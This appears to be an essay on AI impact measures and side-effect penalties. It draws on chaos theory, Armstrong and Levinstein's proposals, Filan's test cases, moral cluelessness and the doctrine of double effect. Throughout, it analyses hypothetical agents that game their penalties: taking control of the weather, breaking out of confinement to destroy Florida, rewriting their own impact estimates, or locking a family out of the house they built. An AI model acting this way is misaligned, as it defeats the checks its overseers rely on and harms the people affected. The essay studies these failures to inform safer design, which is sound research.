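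The size of a change can be a misleading measure of harm even where nothing is chaotic. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases two tonnes of a toxic substance, their impact scores clearly differ. But any penalty makes the system prefer the toxic reaction, and a heavy enough penalty makes it close the plant.

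### An ice age, and hurricanes in the wrong places

In 2019, two years before he interviewed Krakovna, Filan turned Yudkowsky's remarks about the weather into two test cases, both involving a data centre. They appear in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, his collection of situations for checking how a proposed measure would make a system behave.

In "Chaotic Weather", the system can do nothing, cool the building normally or cause a new ice age. The ice age cools the building more efficiently than normal cooling and changes the positions and momenta of the air molecules by the same amount. Filan wants the system to cool the building normally.

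He suggests that the measure should ignore individual molecules and use averages over regions. This is a form of coarse-graining, which treats states of the world as the same when they agree on chosen large-scale features. An ice age now scores very differently from an air conditioner in one building because only the ice age makes whole continents colder. But the averages have to cover long periods as well as large areas because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, small disturbances can still affect coarser features, such as the weather on a particular day.

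Armstrong's early post had taken coarse-graining much further, with a huge set of measurements that included every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the number of funny cat pictures people view each minute. Worlds with similar measurements would count as the same. He admitted that an AI system could in theory take over the cosmos and leave GDP and cat picture views much as they were.

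"Chaotic Hurricanes" gives an example of that kind of gap. Almost anything the system does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, while the total number stays roughly the same. If the system cools the building normally, the storms hit uninhabited land of little economic value. But it can also stop industrial nations' emissions by hitting those nations with hurricanes, without adding to the world's total.

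Suppose there are twelve hurricanes whatever the system does, and all twelve would hit empty land if it did nothing. The impact is the number of storms missing from each category plus the number of extra ones.

| What the measure counts | Impact of normal cooling | Impact of sending the storms to industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes on the whole Earth | 0 | 0 |
| Hurricanes at each exact spot | 24 | 24 |
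| Hurricanes over industrial countries, and over empty land | 0 | 24 |

The worldwide count does not detect the attack. The count by exact spot reaches its maximum even under normal cooling, which also moves every storm, so twelve go missing from their old places and twelve appear in new ones. Only the last count gives the right answer, and it uses boundaries drawn by someone who knew where people live and work.

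A designer who didn't want to use that knowledge could divide the Earth into equal squares and average the storms in each over several decades. This would reveal an agent that kept sending hurricanes to the same countries, because some squares would have more storms than before and others fewer. It would not reveal the single hurricane discussed in Filan's 2021 interview, because one storm hardly changes a long-run average.

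### Taking control of the weather

An agent under a penalty can also try to change the conditions that make its score high. In Yudkowsky's example, again the system that paints cars, the tiny machines in the paint quietly set up a weather-control system during the agent's first task. This doesn't reduce the impact of that task, which has already disturbed the atmosphere. But once the weather is under control, small disturbances no longer grow, so whatever the agent does on its second task will leave the weather almost exactly as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from then on.

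Suppose, using the numbers from the data centre, that the agent expects two tasks, each worth 10 points and each with an impact of 100. Ordinary work earns 20 − 200β over the two. Building the control system adds nothing to the first impact score, which is already at its maximum, and might cut the second from 100 to 1, in which case the agent would earn 20 − 101β. At a weight β of 0.15, ordinary work earns −10, doing nothing earns 0 and taking over the weather earns 4.85. If a designer had chosen that weight because it kept the agent safely idle on a single task, the same weight would make the agent take over the weather when it expected two.

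More tasks make this worse. With ten tasks ahead, controlling the weather beats doing nothing at any weight up to about 0.9. The incentive disappears if the agent cares only about its score on the current task, or if the measure scores weather control according to how much power it involves, which a saturated measure cannot do.

Coarse-graining may not remove an agent's incentive to cancel out butterfly effects. Someone replying to *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* predicted that an agent with a coarse-grained measure would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to do this, keeping the world as close as possible to the course it would have taken without the agent. That could happen wherever the chosen features still depend on a particular day's weather, as harvests and airline timetables do.

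## Measuring by what could be foreseen

Unlike a wingbeat, a steered storm changes what anyone should expect to happen to the city. A designer could therefore measure how much an action changes the agent's predictions, rather than how much it changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein took this approach and wanted to count only changes that someone could predict from the fact that the AI was switched on.

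### Comparing the chances

Their main proposal begins with coarse-graining by millions or billions of variables, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. The AI then estimates the probability of each combination of values twice, first supposing that it was switched on (X) and then supposing that it was not (¬X). The penalty is

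R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

where V is a combination of values and "max" picks out the combination whose probability changes most. To make ¬X a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Suppose a city has a 2 per cent chance of a major hurricane in a given year, and the only variable is whether one strikes. A butterfly's wingbeat the year before doesn't change that chance, but a team of engineers who can steer storms raises it to 90 per cent.

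Wingbeat: | 0.02 − 0.02 | = 0

Steering: | 0.90 − 0.02 | = 0.88

These numbers match both of Filan's verdicts. What people want affects the measure only through the choice of what to track, which here is a city and its storms.

The agent has to work out both probabilities before it compares them. If it instead estimates how likely the year with the wingbeat is to differ from the year without it, it runs into the problem Armstrong noticed in his early post. When the storms in the two versions are unrelated, the chance that exactly one version has a hurricane in the city is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4 per cent. With a hundred such cities, the chance of a difference in at least one is 98 per cent, so the wingbeat again scores near the maximum. Naiff and Goel argue that a measure should count only predictable impact, because people who talk of avoiding side effects usually mean "effects that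 can be somewhat predicted". But their illustrative formula averages the largest difference between the two worlds, and that average is 98 per cent here.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has its own fault. The penalty shrinks as the designer adds variables for safety. Adding ten coin tosses to the list, for example, splits each of the two outcomes, storm and no storm, into 1,024 combinations, and steering then changes the probability of any one combination by only 0.88/1,024, less than a thousandth. Comparing the probabilities of whole sets of combinations, such as all those in which the hurricane strikes, fixes this and brings the figure back to 0.88. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula, and this one seems closer to what they intended.

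They also suggested quite different ways to measure impact. One starts from an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. If nobody can now tell whether this person existed, he or she presumably had very little impact. For an AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world perhaps fifty years later and receives random pieces of data until it can tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI was ever turned on. The less data the reasoner needs, the greater the impact. Steering makes the hurricane 45 times more likely (0.90/0.02), so news of the storm would be more than enough. After a wingbeat, the reasoner would need something close to a complete description of the atmosphere.

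Another suggestion was to compare only the shapes of the two probability distributions, because a powerful AI would probably make the future much less open. But if the engineers raised the chance of a hurricane from 2 to 98 per cent, the two distributions would have exactly the same shape, with one likely outcome and one unlikely one, so the measure would give zero. Armstrong and Levinstein saw the general danger that an AI could reshape the world for its own purposes while the distribution kept a harmless shape.

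### Breakfast before an election

In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein say the choice of breakfast should not count as high impact, since "all sorts of minor effects" could have swung an election that close.

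Their formula also gives a low score, but the reason is the AI's ignorance. The election is close enough for breakfast to change the result, but if the AI cannot tell how breakfast will affect the voter, its estimate of Alice's chances is the same with or without the apricots, and the impact is zero. If it knows that apricots will make Alice win and biscuits will make Bob win, the impact is 1, even if many other things could also have changed the result.

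Filan's 2019 test cases include a version of this story in which the effect of each breakfast is fixed. Charlie has the deciding vote. Without the AI, he would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, but after eating them he would vote for Bob. Filan understood Armstrong and Levinstein to want the AI to serve biscuits, but he was not sure they were right. He thought an agent free to settle many close calls could have too much influence over important features of the world. He also considered a case in which only this AI could cook the best breakfast in existence, which would again change Charlie's vote. He felt instinctively that the AI should make the normal breakfast, and he took this as some reason to favour apricots in the original case.

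A numerical example supports his worry. Suppose an AI can raise one party's chances from 50 to 60 per cent in each of a hundred independent elections. The impact on any single election is 0.1, but the party's chance of winning more than half of them rises from 46 to 97 per cent, an impact of 0.51. Measuring the impact on each election separately therefore misses most of what the AI has done. Including the total number of wins in the measure would capture it.

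The drawback of including totals is that many slight, harmless influences also add up to something predictable, and a useful AI will have plenty of them. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that even the news that an AI had done something might spread and affect policy, the economy and the later development of AI. In that case, every setting of the penalty might either stop the AI from doing anything or allow it to have a large impact.

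### Poison without named victims

Yudkowsky thought that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the agent's picture of the world with the world itself. He asked whether an agent may release a poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt, if only foreseeable harm counts.

The natural reply is that the agent can foresee deaths without knowing who will die. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 10,000 die each year, give or take 100. A poison that kills 1,000 people at random raises each inhabitant's risk of dying that year from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. A measure that tracks named individuals gives an impact of 0.001. A measure that tracks the number of deaths gives almost 1, because a year with more than 10,500 deaths goes from practically impossible to practically certain.

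This answers most of the objection and also distinguishes the poison from the butterfly, because the poison raises the expected number of deaths. Like the poison, a wingbeat has victims nobody can name, since some people will die in storms that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But it also spares others, and as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the expected number of deaths stays the same.

Smaller poisonings are harder to deal with. If the poison kills ten people instead of 1,000, the death toll rises by a tenth of its ordinary variation. The probability of any given range of death tolls rises by at most about 4 percentage points, so a measure that compares probabilities gives at most about 0.04. Nobody could infer the poisoning from the total, and by the standard of the forgotten Londoner it would hardly count, even though it killed ten people and the agent knew it would kill about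 that many.

A designer can avoid this by comparing expected numbers instead of probabilities. The expected death toll rises by ten whether or not the increase stands out from the noise. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals works this way. It takes a large collection of utility functions, each of which scores worlds by some standard, and measures how much the expected score on any of them changes when the AI is on. If one of the functions counted deaths, its expected score would change by ten.

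That proposal also lets the comparison use any of a large set of background facts. If these include the exact state of the atmosphere, a wingbeat does change the expected number of deaths, at least for a reasoner who can do the calculation. The designer would therefore have to restrict the set to coarse facts, like those a newspaper might print. All of this assumes that the agent knows the substance is poisonous, so it doesn't cover an agent that never bothered to find out.

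### The sneeze that saved Florida

In 2012, commenters on Armstrong's early post about reduced impact argued about whether a small disturbance can have a foreseeable effect on the weather. Yudkowsky maintained that physics is too unstable for a penalty on impact to work, since even transistors switching in a sealed computer disturb the world outside, and the disturbance spreads. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. Shuffling electrons one way instead of another may change a great deal, but it gives the AI no reason to think any particular event more likely.

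Yudkowsky answered with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a program will ever halt. The AI says yes, the person sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI's penalty grows with any departure from the world as it would have been, so it breaks out of its confinement and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

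To do this, the AI would have to know about the hurricane that the sneeze prevented. Christiano proposed treating a hurricane as the result of a million events, where changing any one of them reverses the outcome. The sneeze then determines whether the hurricane hits Florida, but anyone who is ignorant of even one of the other events will still put the chance of a hurricane at 50 per cent, whether or not the sneeze happens.

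Another participant objected that nobody is completely ignorant of the other events, and that a little information about each is enough to make the sneeze informative. This is correct, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose there are only 100 other events, a hurricane strikes if an odd number of events occur (counting the sneeze), and the AI has the same probability p of guessing each of the others correctly. The sneeze then changes the probability of a hurricane by (2p − 1)¹⁰⁰.

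| Reliability of each guess | Change in the hurricane's probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.0000000002 |
| 99% | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 |

With a million other events, even 99.9 per cent would be useless. Real storms don't work like odd-and-even puzzles, but Christiano only had to assume that they are sensitive to very many things at once.

He had the stronger argument about chaos, but Yudkowsky's side was right that some large consequences of small acts don't come about through chaos. The participant who had objected to Christiano's model offered a second story, in which the AI's "yes" amounts to a proof of a theorem, the theorem leads to new physics, and the physics leads to a new energy source. An AI might well foresee such a chain, and refusing to answer would also reveal information. Yudkowsky said that one predictable case was enough to defeat the hope that every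 case would be like the sneeze.

Christiano was defending only a narrow use, in which the computer is well insulated, the penalty covers only the next hour, and everything except the answer is destroyed before anyone reads the answer. He doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that left an AI useful for much else.

### A better forecaster

Every row of the table has the same sneeze and the same storm, and only the AI's knowledge differs. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that an AI's difficulty in predicting an outcome brings the two probabilities closer together, which helps to distinguish small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones. It follows that an AI's old actions will count as having more impact once it learns to predict better.

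If the delivery drone could calculate the weather a year ahead, including the effect of its own rotors, it could work out which departure times would lead to a hurricane striking the city. If 2 per cent of departure times would do so, and the drone could choose among 200 times with unrelated outcomes, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one would lead to a hurricane. The drone could then bring a hurricane to the city just by choosing when to take off, without any equipment for the purpose.

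The measure would correctly give that departure an impact of 1, but it would also give about 1 to every other departure, because the drone would know that each would change which storms occur next year. This is saturation again, and it sets in just when the agent has become dangerous. Counting foreseeable effects therefore distinguishes the butterfly from the deliberate hurricane only while the agent cannot foresee how a butterfly affects the weather.

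This may never become a practical problem with the weather. If Palmer is right that better measurements can't extend forecasts past about two weeks, no drone will ever plan a hurricane a year ahead. But the problem remains within those two weeks, and nobody has shown that elections or stock markets have a similar limit on forecasting.

With better foresight, the measure also counts effects that nobody minds. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years this will shift the planets' orbits noticeably, by an amount it can estimate. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. An effect can therefore be foreseeable and enormous without being what anyone meant by a side effect, so somebody has to decide which variables matter.

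Naiff and Goel worry more generally about how an agent's sense of what counts as "low impact" might change when it revises its picture of the world. A person who loses their faith, for example, may stop seeing private blasphemy as momentous and come to think it has no consequences at all. A designer would want the agent's judgments of impact to stay close to human ones through such revisions, but Naiff and Goel found hardly any research on how to ensure this.

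An agent that computes its penalty from its own beliefs can also lower the penalty by changing those beliefs. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is stronger than the familiar incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that has changed its beliefs to rate its actions as harmless is free to pursue its goals in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the reply that an AI committed to low impact would have reason not to distort its estimates, but did not find it fully reassuring. For example, if the program defines the estimates as the output of a certain box, the AI can modify the box.

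Using someone else's foresight is not obviously better. If the penalty depends on what the designers predicted, a system that understands more than they do can cause harm they failed to predict without being penalized. An ideal reasoner who knows everything could foresee the effects of every beat of a butterfly's wings.

### Dependence without a change in the odds

Christiano's claim about the sneeze has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, distinguishes two ways a tornado might depend on a butterfly. It depends counterfactually if it would not have happened without the flap, and probabilistically if the flap made it more likely. Philosophers have long studied cases with probabilistic but no counterfactual dependence. For example, roosters crow before sunrise, but the sun would still rise if they were silent. Park argues that the butterfly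 effect is the reverse, with counterfactual but no probabilistic dependence.

The argument uses a property of chaotic systems called mixing. A drop of ink in a glass of water ends up spread evenly through the glass, wherever it went in. In the same way, a range of similar starting states ends up spread over all the weather that the atmosphere can produce. "The butterfly flaps" describes such a range, because a butterfly can flap in countless slightly different ways, and so does "the butterfly does not flap". After enough time, the same fraction of each range leads to a tornado:

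P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

Park says this is true even if the rest of the atmosphere is fixed exactly. Only the exact details of the flap, combined with the exact state of everything else, would determine whether the tornado occurs.

The counterfactual dependence follows from the same fact. Suppose the butterfly flapped and a tornado later struck a particular town. Removing the flap amounts to rolling the dice again, and a tornado in that town at that hour was always very unlikely, so without the flap it very probably would not have happened. In the hurricane example, a city hit after a wingbeat would have had a 98 per cent chance of escaping without it, even though the wingbeat did not raise the city's risk.

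Someone who sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas also leaves the tornado's probability unchanged, but only because the sneeze could not affect the tornado in time. Equal probabilities can therefore mean either that an act changes nothing important or that it has large but unpredictable effects. A measure that compares probabilities treats the two cases alike, which is an advantage for Filan's purposes.

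Park thinks there is no correct answer to whether the flap causes the tornado. In ordinary life, causes make a difference to their effects and do so predictably, so people who use the word never have to decide whether predictability is part of its meaning. A butterfly's flap can make a difference to whether a tornado forms, but because weather is chaotic, nobody can predict that difference. The concept of a cause is useful mainly because it helps people control things, and people can't use butterflies to control tornadoes.

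If Park is right, some of the difficulty with side effects comes from the ambiguity of the word "effect". Summing the distances that atoms move counts everything that would have been different without the agent, which in a chaotic world is nearly everything. Armstrong and Levinstein count only what depends predictably on the agent. This suits a designer who wants to prevent an AI from controlling things, since control requires predictability. However, Park's result is about long periods and butterflies that nobody has selected. Huang chose where to seed the air around the simulated Sandy, and the odds did change.

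A designer who uses probabilities also avoids the awkward question of exactly what would have happened if the AI had done nothing (the baseline). Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers the foundations of objective consequentialism, a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences, "highly dubious". He examines three ways of rescuing it: looking only at short-term consequences described in fairly general terms, using objective probabilities, or using the probabilities that the evidence supports. Designers of impact measures have tried much the same repairs, using short time windows, coarse-graining and penalties based on an agent's beliefs.

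### Cluelessness and paralysis

Moral philosophers came to the butterfly problem by thinking about births. Who is born depends on exactly when conception takes place, so almost anything that alters people's timetables eventually changes who exists. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger now could change the weather and so delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and the future takes another course.

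James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on this in 2000. In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument in steps. An action that affects who exists will normally have "massive and inscrutable" consequences. Many of the most important actions affect who exists, and a great many trivial actions lead to such actions. The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

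The usual reply uses the same reasoning as the probability measure does for wingbeats. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit had no reason to think one more likely than the other. The unforeseeable consequences therefore make no difference to the expected value of either choice. But the actual consequences need not cancel out. If an act changes 10,000 later events, each equally likely to become one unit better or one unit worse, the total will typically be about 100 units above or below zero, and the bandit cannot know which.

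*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) offers a modest defense of the reply. It argues that the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out, has no independent justification, but that practical reasoning of any kind would be impossible without it. A later answer to Lenman, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters is separate from what anyone can keep track of. Yudkowsky's complaint about poison rests on a similar thought, that an unforeseen death is as bad as a foreseen one, even if only the foreseen one can guide a decision.

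Hilary Greaves (2016) accepted the reply only for some cases. One is wondering whether helping an old woman across the road will lead to a disaster centuries later. For every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Someone who gives money to prevent malaria has reason to think that it will affect the size of future populations, with some grounds for thinking this will be good and others for thinking it will be bad. Indifference would be arbitrary here. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

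Seeding a hurricane with dry ice is a harder case than the butterfly, which is about as simple as a case can be. Langmuir and the Weather Bureau had evidence on both sides in 1947 and could not agree. If an AI's evidence is equally consistent with seeding leaving a city's risk at 2 per cent and with seeding raising it to 10 per cent, the impact could be anywhere from 0 to 0.08. The formula requires a single number, so the AI will have to choose one, and its decision about whether to seed the storm may depend on that guess.

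Lenman directed his objection at consequentialists, but Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that their opponents are worse off. Many of these opponents hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Now imagine someone deciding whether to drive across town. The drive delays other people, changes who is born and so, over the centuries, leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It also prevents about as many. Suppose it causes 1,000 and prevents 1,000, and suppose that a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented:

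1,000 − (2 × 1,000) = −1,000

Staying at home scores zero, because the driver then merely allows whatever deaths follow. The same calculation applies to nearly every other action, which implies that people should do as little as possible, a conclusion Mogensen and MacAskill regard as absurd. Appealing to foresight does not obviously avoid this conclusion, because the driver, like the poisoner, can be fairly sure that there will be victims without knowing who they are.

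An impact measure that weighs losses more heavily than gains can have the same problem. If it compares expected totals, it assigns the drive no impact, because the expected number of deaths has not changed. If it counts losses and gains separately in each possible future and then averages, it penalizes every movement, and the machine does nothing. Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to solve the problem by accepting a very demanding duty to benefit people in the distant future, so that the good an agent does on purpose can outweigh the harm it does by accident. A designer of low-impact machines can hardly use this solution, because a machine that made up for its butterfly effects by improving the next thousand years would have exactly the sort of impact the penalty was meant to prevent.

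## Sorting effects by the aim and the task

The driver in the paralysis argument can be fairly sure that crossing town will lead to deaths, but the driver isn't trying to kill anyone. Someone who sends a hurricane into a city is trying to hit the city. This difference remains even if both know equally well what will follow, so perhaps the hurricane counts against the agent because the agent steers towards it. (In daily speech an intended storm is no side effect at all, but the question here is which of an action's unrequired effects should count.)

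A penalty based on aim handles the drone that can forecast next year's weather better than one based on foresight. Every departure time changes which storms occur in ways the drone can predict, so a penalty on foreseeable change is near its maximum for all of them. But a drone that leaves when the parcel is ready hasn't chosen its departure time to cause a storm, whereas one that searches 200 departure times for one that leads to a hurricane has. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that agents have an incentive to achieve their impact through butterfly effects if designers don't penalize them, and that she expected other strange incentives if designers do. Penalizing only the effects that an agent seeks might avoid both problems, if someone can tell which effects it is seeking.

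### End, means and side effect

Moral philosophers have sorted effects by aim at least since Thomas Aquinas, who argued that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender need intend only one of them. The doctrine of double effect, which developed from this argument, divides what an agent brings about into the end, the means, and effects the agent merely foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version in which an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act itself is at least morally indifferent, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

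The destruction of a city or town can be an end, a means or a foreseen side effect. For an enemy who hates a city, its destruction is the end. For the AI system that sends a hurricane to reduce electricity use, it is a means. If engineers push a storm away from a city of five million, knowing that it will now hit a town of 50,000, the damage to the town is a foreseen side effect. Under the doctrine, only the engineers might be acting permissibly.

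The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes a version of the two bombers that the philosopher Michael Bratman used to examine the difference between means and side effects. Strategic Bomber attacks a plant and Terror Bomber attacks a school, and each knows that the children will die. If somebody evacuates the children the night before, Strategic Bomber still flies, but Terror Bomber no longer has a reason to attack the school and must look for other victims.

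A similar test works for storms. If a simulated storm drifts 50 kilometres off course, a system steering it towards a city will intervene again to bring it back. If the weather caused by a drone's flight turns out differently, the drone does nothing, because its plan never depended on that weather. An engineer could run this test without any opinion on whether hurricanes are bad. Aim therefore looks like the difference Filan was asking for between his cases, one that does not depend on what people want.

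However, not aiming at a harm excuses less than people often suppose. Bratman accepted the distinction between means and side effects without assuming that it could "bear so much moral weight". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may aim only to relieve the pain, but that relief is far too small a good to justify the death.

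Defenders of the doctrine also expect agents to look for less harmful alternatives. One traditional version requires agents to get the good effect without the bad one if they can. Michael Walzer argued that agents who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce that harm. Designers want the same from the robot, which should go round the vase even if that takes a second longer. The requirement that protects the vase is close to the task sense of "side effect" and has little to do with the robot's aim.

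### How finely to describe an intention

A terror bomber could claim that he only needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead. If they all stood up unharmed afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. By this reasoning, their deaths are only a foreseen side effect of making them look dead.

Few people would accept this excuse, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem, which *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes as the problem of telling apart closely related parts of an action. In *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, Delaney describes the worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely followed by a foreseen bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

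The excuse is more plausible for a machine. The search that Hakim and Agrawal used to turn Hurricane Fiona towards the American coast rewarded low pressure there and had no term for buildings or people. It would have produced the same storm if every town on that coast had been inland. A system that wrecked a real city in this way would have aimed at low pressure, so the ruined city would be a side effect even in the philosophers' sense.

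Describing aims more coarsely creates the opposite problem. If aiming at low pressure over a city counts as aiming at the city's ruin because the two are so close, then a drone that pushes air down to fly arguably aims to change the weather. Somebody has to decide which descriptions are close enough, and the storm test doesn't settle this, because its result depends on which feature of the storm the engineer chooses to vary.

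Warren Quinn proposed a way around the problem, which is to ask whether harm comes to the victims because the agent deliberately involved them in something to further its purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. This test covers the terror bomber, who uses the civilians even if he needs them only to look dead. It also covers the system that saves electricity by cutting off a city's residents, but not the engineers who divert a storm, because they want nothing from the town in its new path. But an agent that models only air pressure isn't using anybody, so the test would not cover it either. To change that, the designer would have to teach the system which parts of the world are people, which would already tell it something about what matters.

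### Building a house for a family

Engineers can avoid questions about intention by looking at the order of causes instead. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule of this kind, using the example of an AI system that has to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not destroy nearby houses for materials, but the designer can't simply penalize all large effects, because the house is supposed to have a large effect on the family's life.

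They call the family's improved situation a follow-on effect, which they roughly define as one "causally downstream from the achievement of the goal". The destruction of the neighbours' houses is a side effect because it comes from the way the system builds.

Suppose the system loses half a point for each unit of impact (β = 0.5), and using the neighbours' houses as materials makes the job a little cheaper. All the numbers are invented.

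| Plan | Task score | Impact of the work | Impact of the family living there | Total if all effects count | Total if follow-on effects are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy materials | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Buy materials, then lock the family out | 10 | 3 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Strip the neighbours' houses | 12 | 22 | 6 | −2 | 1 |

Without any penalty, the system strips the neighbours' houses for materials. With a penalty on every effect, it builds the house but locks the family out. Taylor and colleagues saw this failure in measures like Armstrong and Levinstein's, and expected it to be especially serious for large tasks such as curing cancer. If the penalty exempts follow-on effects, the system buys its materials and lets the family move in.

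Taylor and colleagues suggested sorting the effects with causal counterfactuals, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into mathematical form. In a simple version, we would keep everything the system did, remove the finished house and work out what happens next. The neighbours' houses would still be gone, so their loss is a side effect, but the family would be homeless, so its better life was a follow-on effect.

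This sorting also gives the right result in an example of Krakovna's, in which an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and burglars get in. The burglars would still get in if the agent got no groceries, so the agent should be penalized for the burglary, which gives it a reason to shut the door.

Taylor and colleagues saw that the rule misclassifies some effects in both directions. If the house is badly designed and collapses years later, the collapse is downstream of the goal even though nobody wants it. Everybody accepts that materials take money, but spending it isn't downstream of the goal. They suggested that the system ask its operator about such effects.

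Krakovna still regarded this as an open problem in 2021. Filan had pointed out to her that people who survive cancer go on to do all sorts of things, and that a general-purpose tool like the internet has more good consequences than a designer could write into a score. She considered resetting the baseline once the task is complete, an idea she called "a bit hacky". The system would then compare its actions with a world that already contains the house, so it would have no reason to keep the family out.

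In one of Filan's test cases, a system has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running, but has not yet added the safety features. If the baseline resets then, the escape of radiation counts as part of the normal course of events, and the system is penalized for preventing it.

The rule works for a hurricane that saves electricity, because the storm comes before the saving and causes it. It is harder to apply to the butterfly. A drone's rotors disturb the air whether or not the parcel arrives, so next year's weather is a side effect of the flight, and the rule should penalize the drone for it. But the customer who comes to the door for the parcel also disturbs the air. After about four months, at Lorenz's rate, every storm on Earth also depends on the parcel's having arrived, and the rule would exempt them all. The drone is therefore penalized for all of next year's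 weather or none of it, depending on how the designer treats effects with two causes.

### Pink cars

Yudkowsky's system that paints cars pink shows why a designer would want to exempt follow-on effects, and also why the exemption is dangerous. The owners are supposed to notice the new colour. In Filan's version, an owner announces it on a social network called the FaceBlockchain, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The system could cancel this impact by tricking the owner into not noticing the paint. Similarly, a system that cures cancer might kill enough people to bring the death rate back to its old level. If follow-on effects are exempt, neither system has a reason to do this.

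But Yudkowsky's microscopic machines also do their harm after the system has reached its goal, since they keep copying themselves once the cars are pink. He asked what distinguishes that harm from the owner's delight.

Removing the goal from the story helps if the machines only carry the paint. They would still copy themselves without the pink, so the copying is a side effect. But if the machines are the paint, removing the pink removes them too and the copying stops. By this test, the destruction of the biosphere then counts as a follow-on effect of having a pink car. A designer could reply that the goal was only the colour, and that we should imagine the same machines in grey. That may be right, but it depends on choosing a finer description of the goal, and the terror bomber also relied on his choice of description.

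Describing the goal more finely doesn't help if the machines start copying themselves only when they detect that the last car is pink, because the harm is then downstream of the goal however the goal is described. Similarly, a system could build equipment that steers a hurricane into a city as soon as a parcel arrives. An agent with anything to gain from an effect could make the effect exempt by having the completed task trigger it.

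Yudkowsky considered a fix that doesn't mention values, in which the designer could exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task share and count the unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, while only a few lead to machines that consume the biosphere.

This works fairly well on Filan's pair. Almost every way of delivering a parcel changes next year's weather, and hardly any way of saving electricity sends a hurricane into a city. But the designer also needs a rule for counting the ways to do a task. A clever system might know a million recipes for self-copying paint and only a thousand for ordinary paint, which would make copying typical. A typical effect may also be unacceptable. Yudkowsky's example is a system that has to shut down a nuclear plant. Even if most ways of shutting it down release some radiation, people would want the system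 to err on the side of preventing a release.

He also thought an impact measure might be useful even if the line between good and bad follow-on effects depends on values. Designers might need to permit only a few effects, such as cured patients feeling healthier and using more resources, and could penalize everything else. With a short list like that, a drone would still be penalized for its effects on the weather, but the family would be allowed into its house.

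### Looking for the aim inside the system

After Krakovna remarked that AI systems, unlike humans, could cause butterfly effects on purpose, Filan suggested looking inside the systems. In a comment on his own 2019 test cases, he said he was probably most excited about methods that would reveal when a system is "deliberately optimising for a part of the world" that people don't want it to care about. One example he gave was which people will make up the long-term future population. A driver changes who is born without trying to, which is quite different from a system choosing its route in order to change who is born.

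Filan's idea is attractive because it would allow a useful machine to have any number of butterfly effects as long as it didn't choose among them. It would also work before any harm was done, whereas the storm test needs a simulation good enough to fool the system.

He thought it had a major drawback, because it might require several philosophical advances in understanding what it means for a thought to refer to something, and a better account of optimisation. An engineer who finds a pattern of activity that is strong whenever the system plans a storm still has to establish whether the pattern represents the city, the pressure at a grid point, or the system's expected score. This is the closeness problem applied to neurons. The engineer must also distinguish steering towards a result from merely producing it, as a river does when it reaches the sea.

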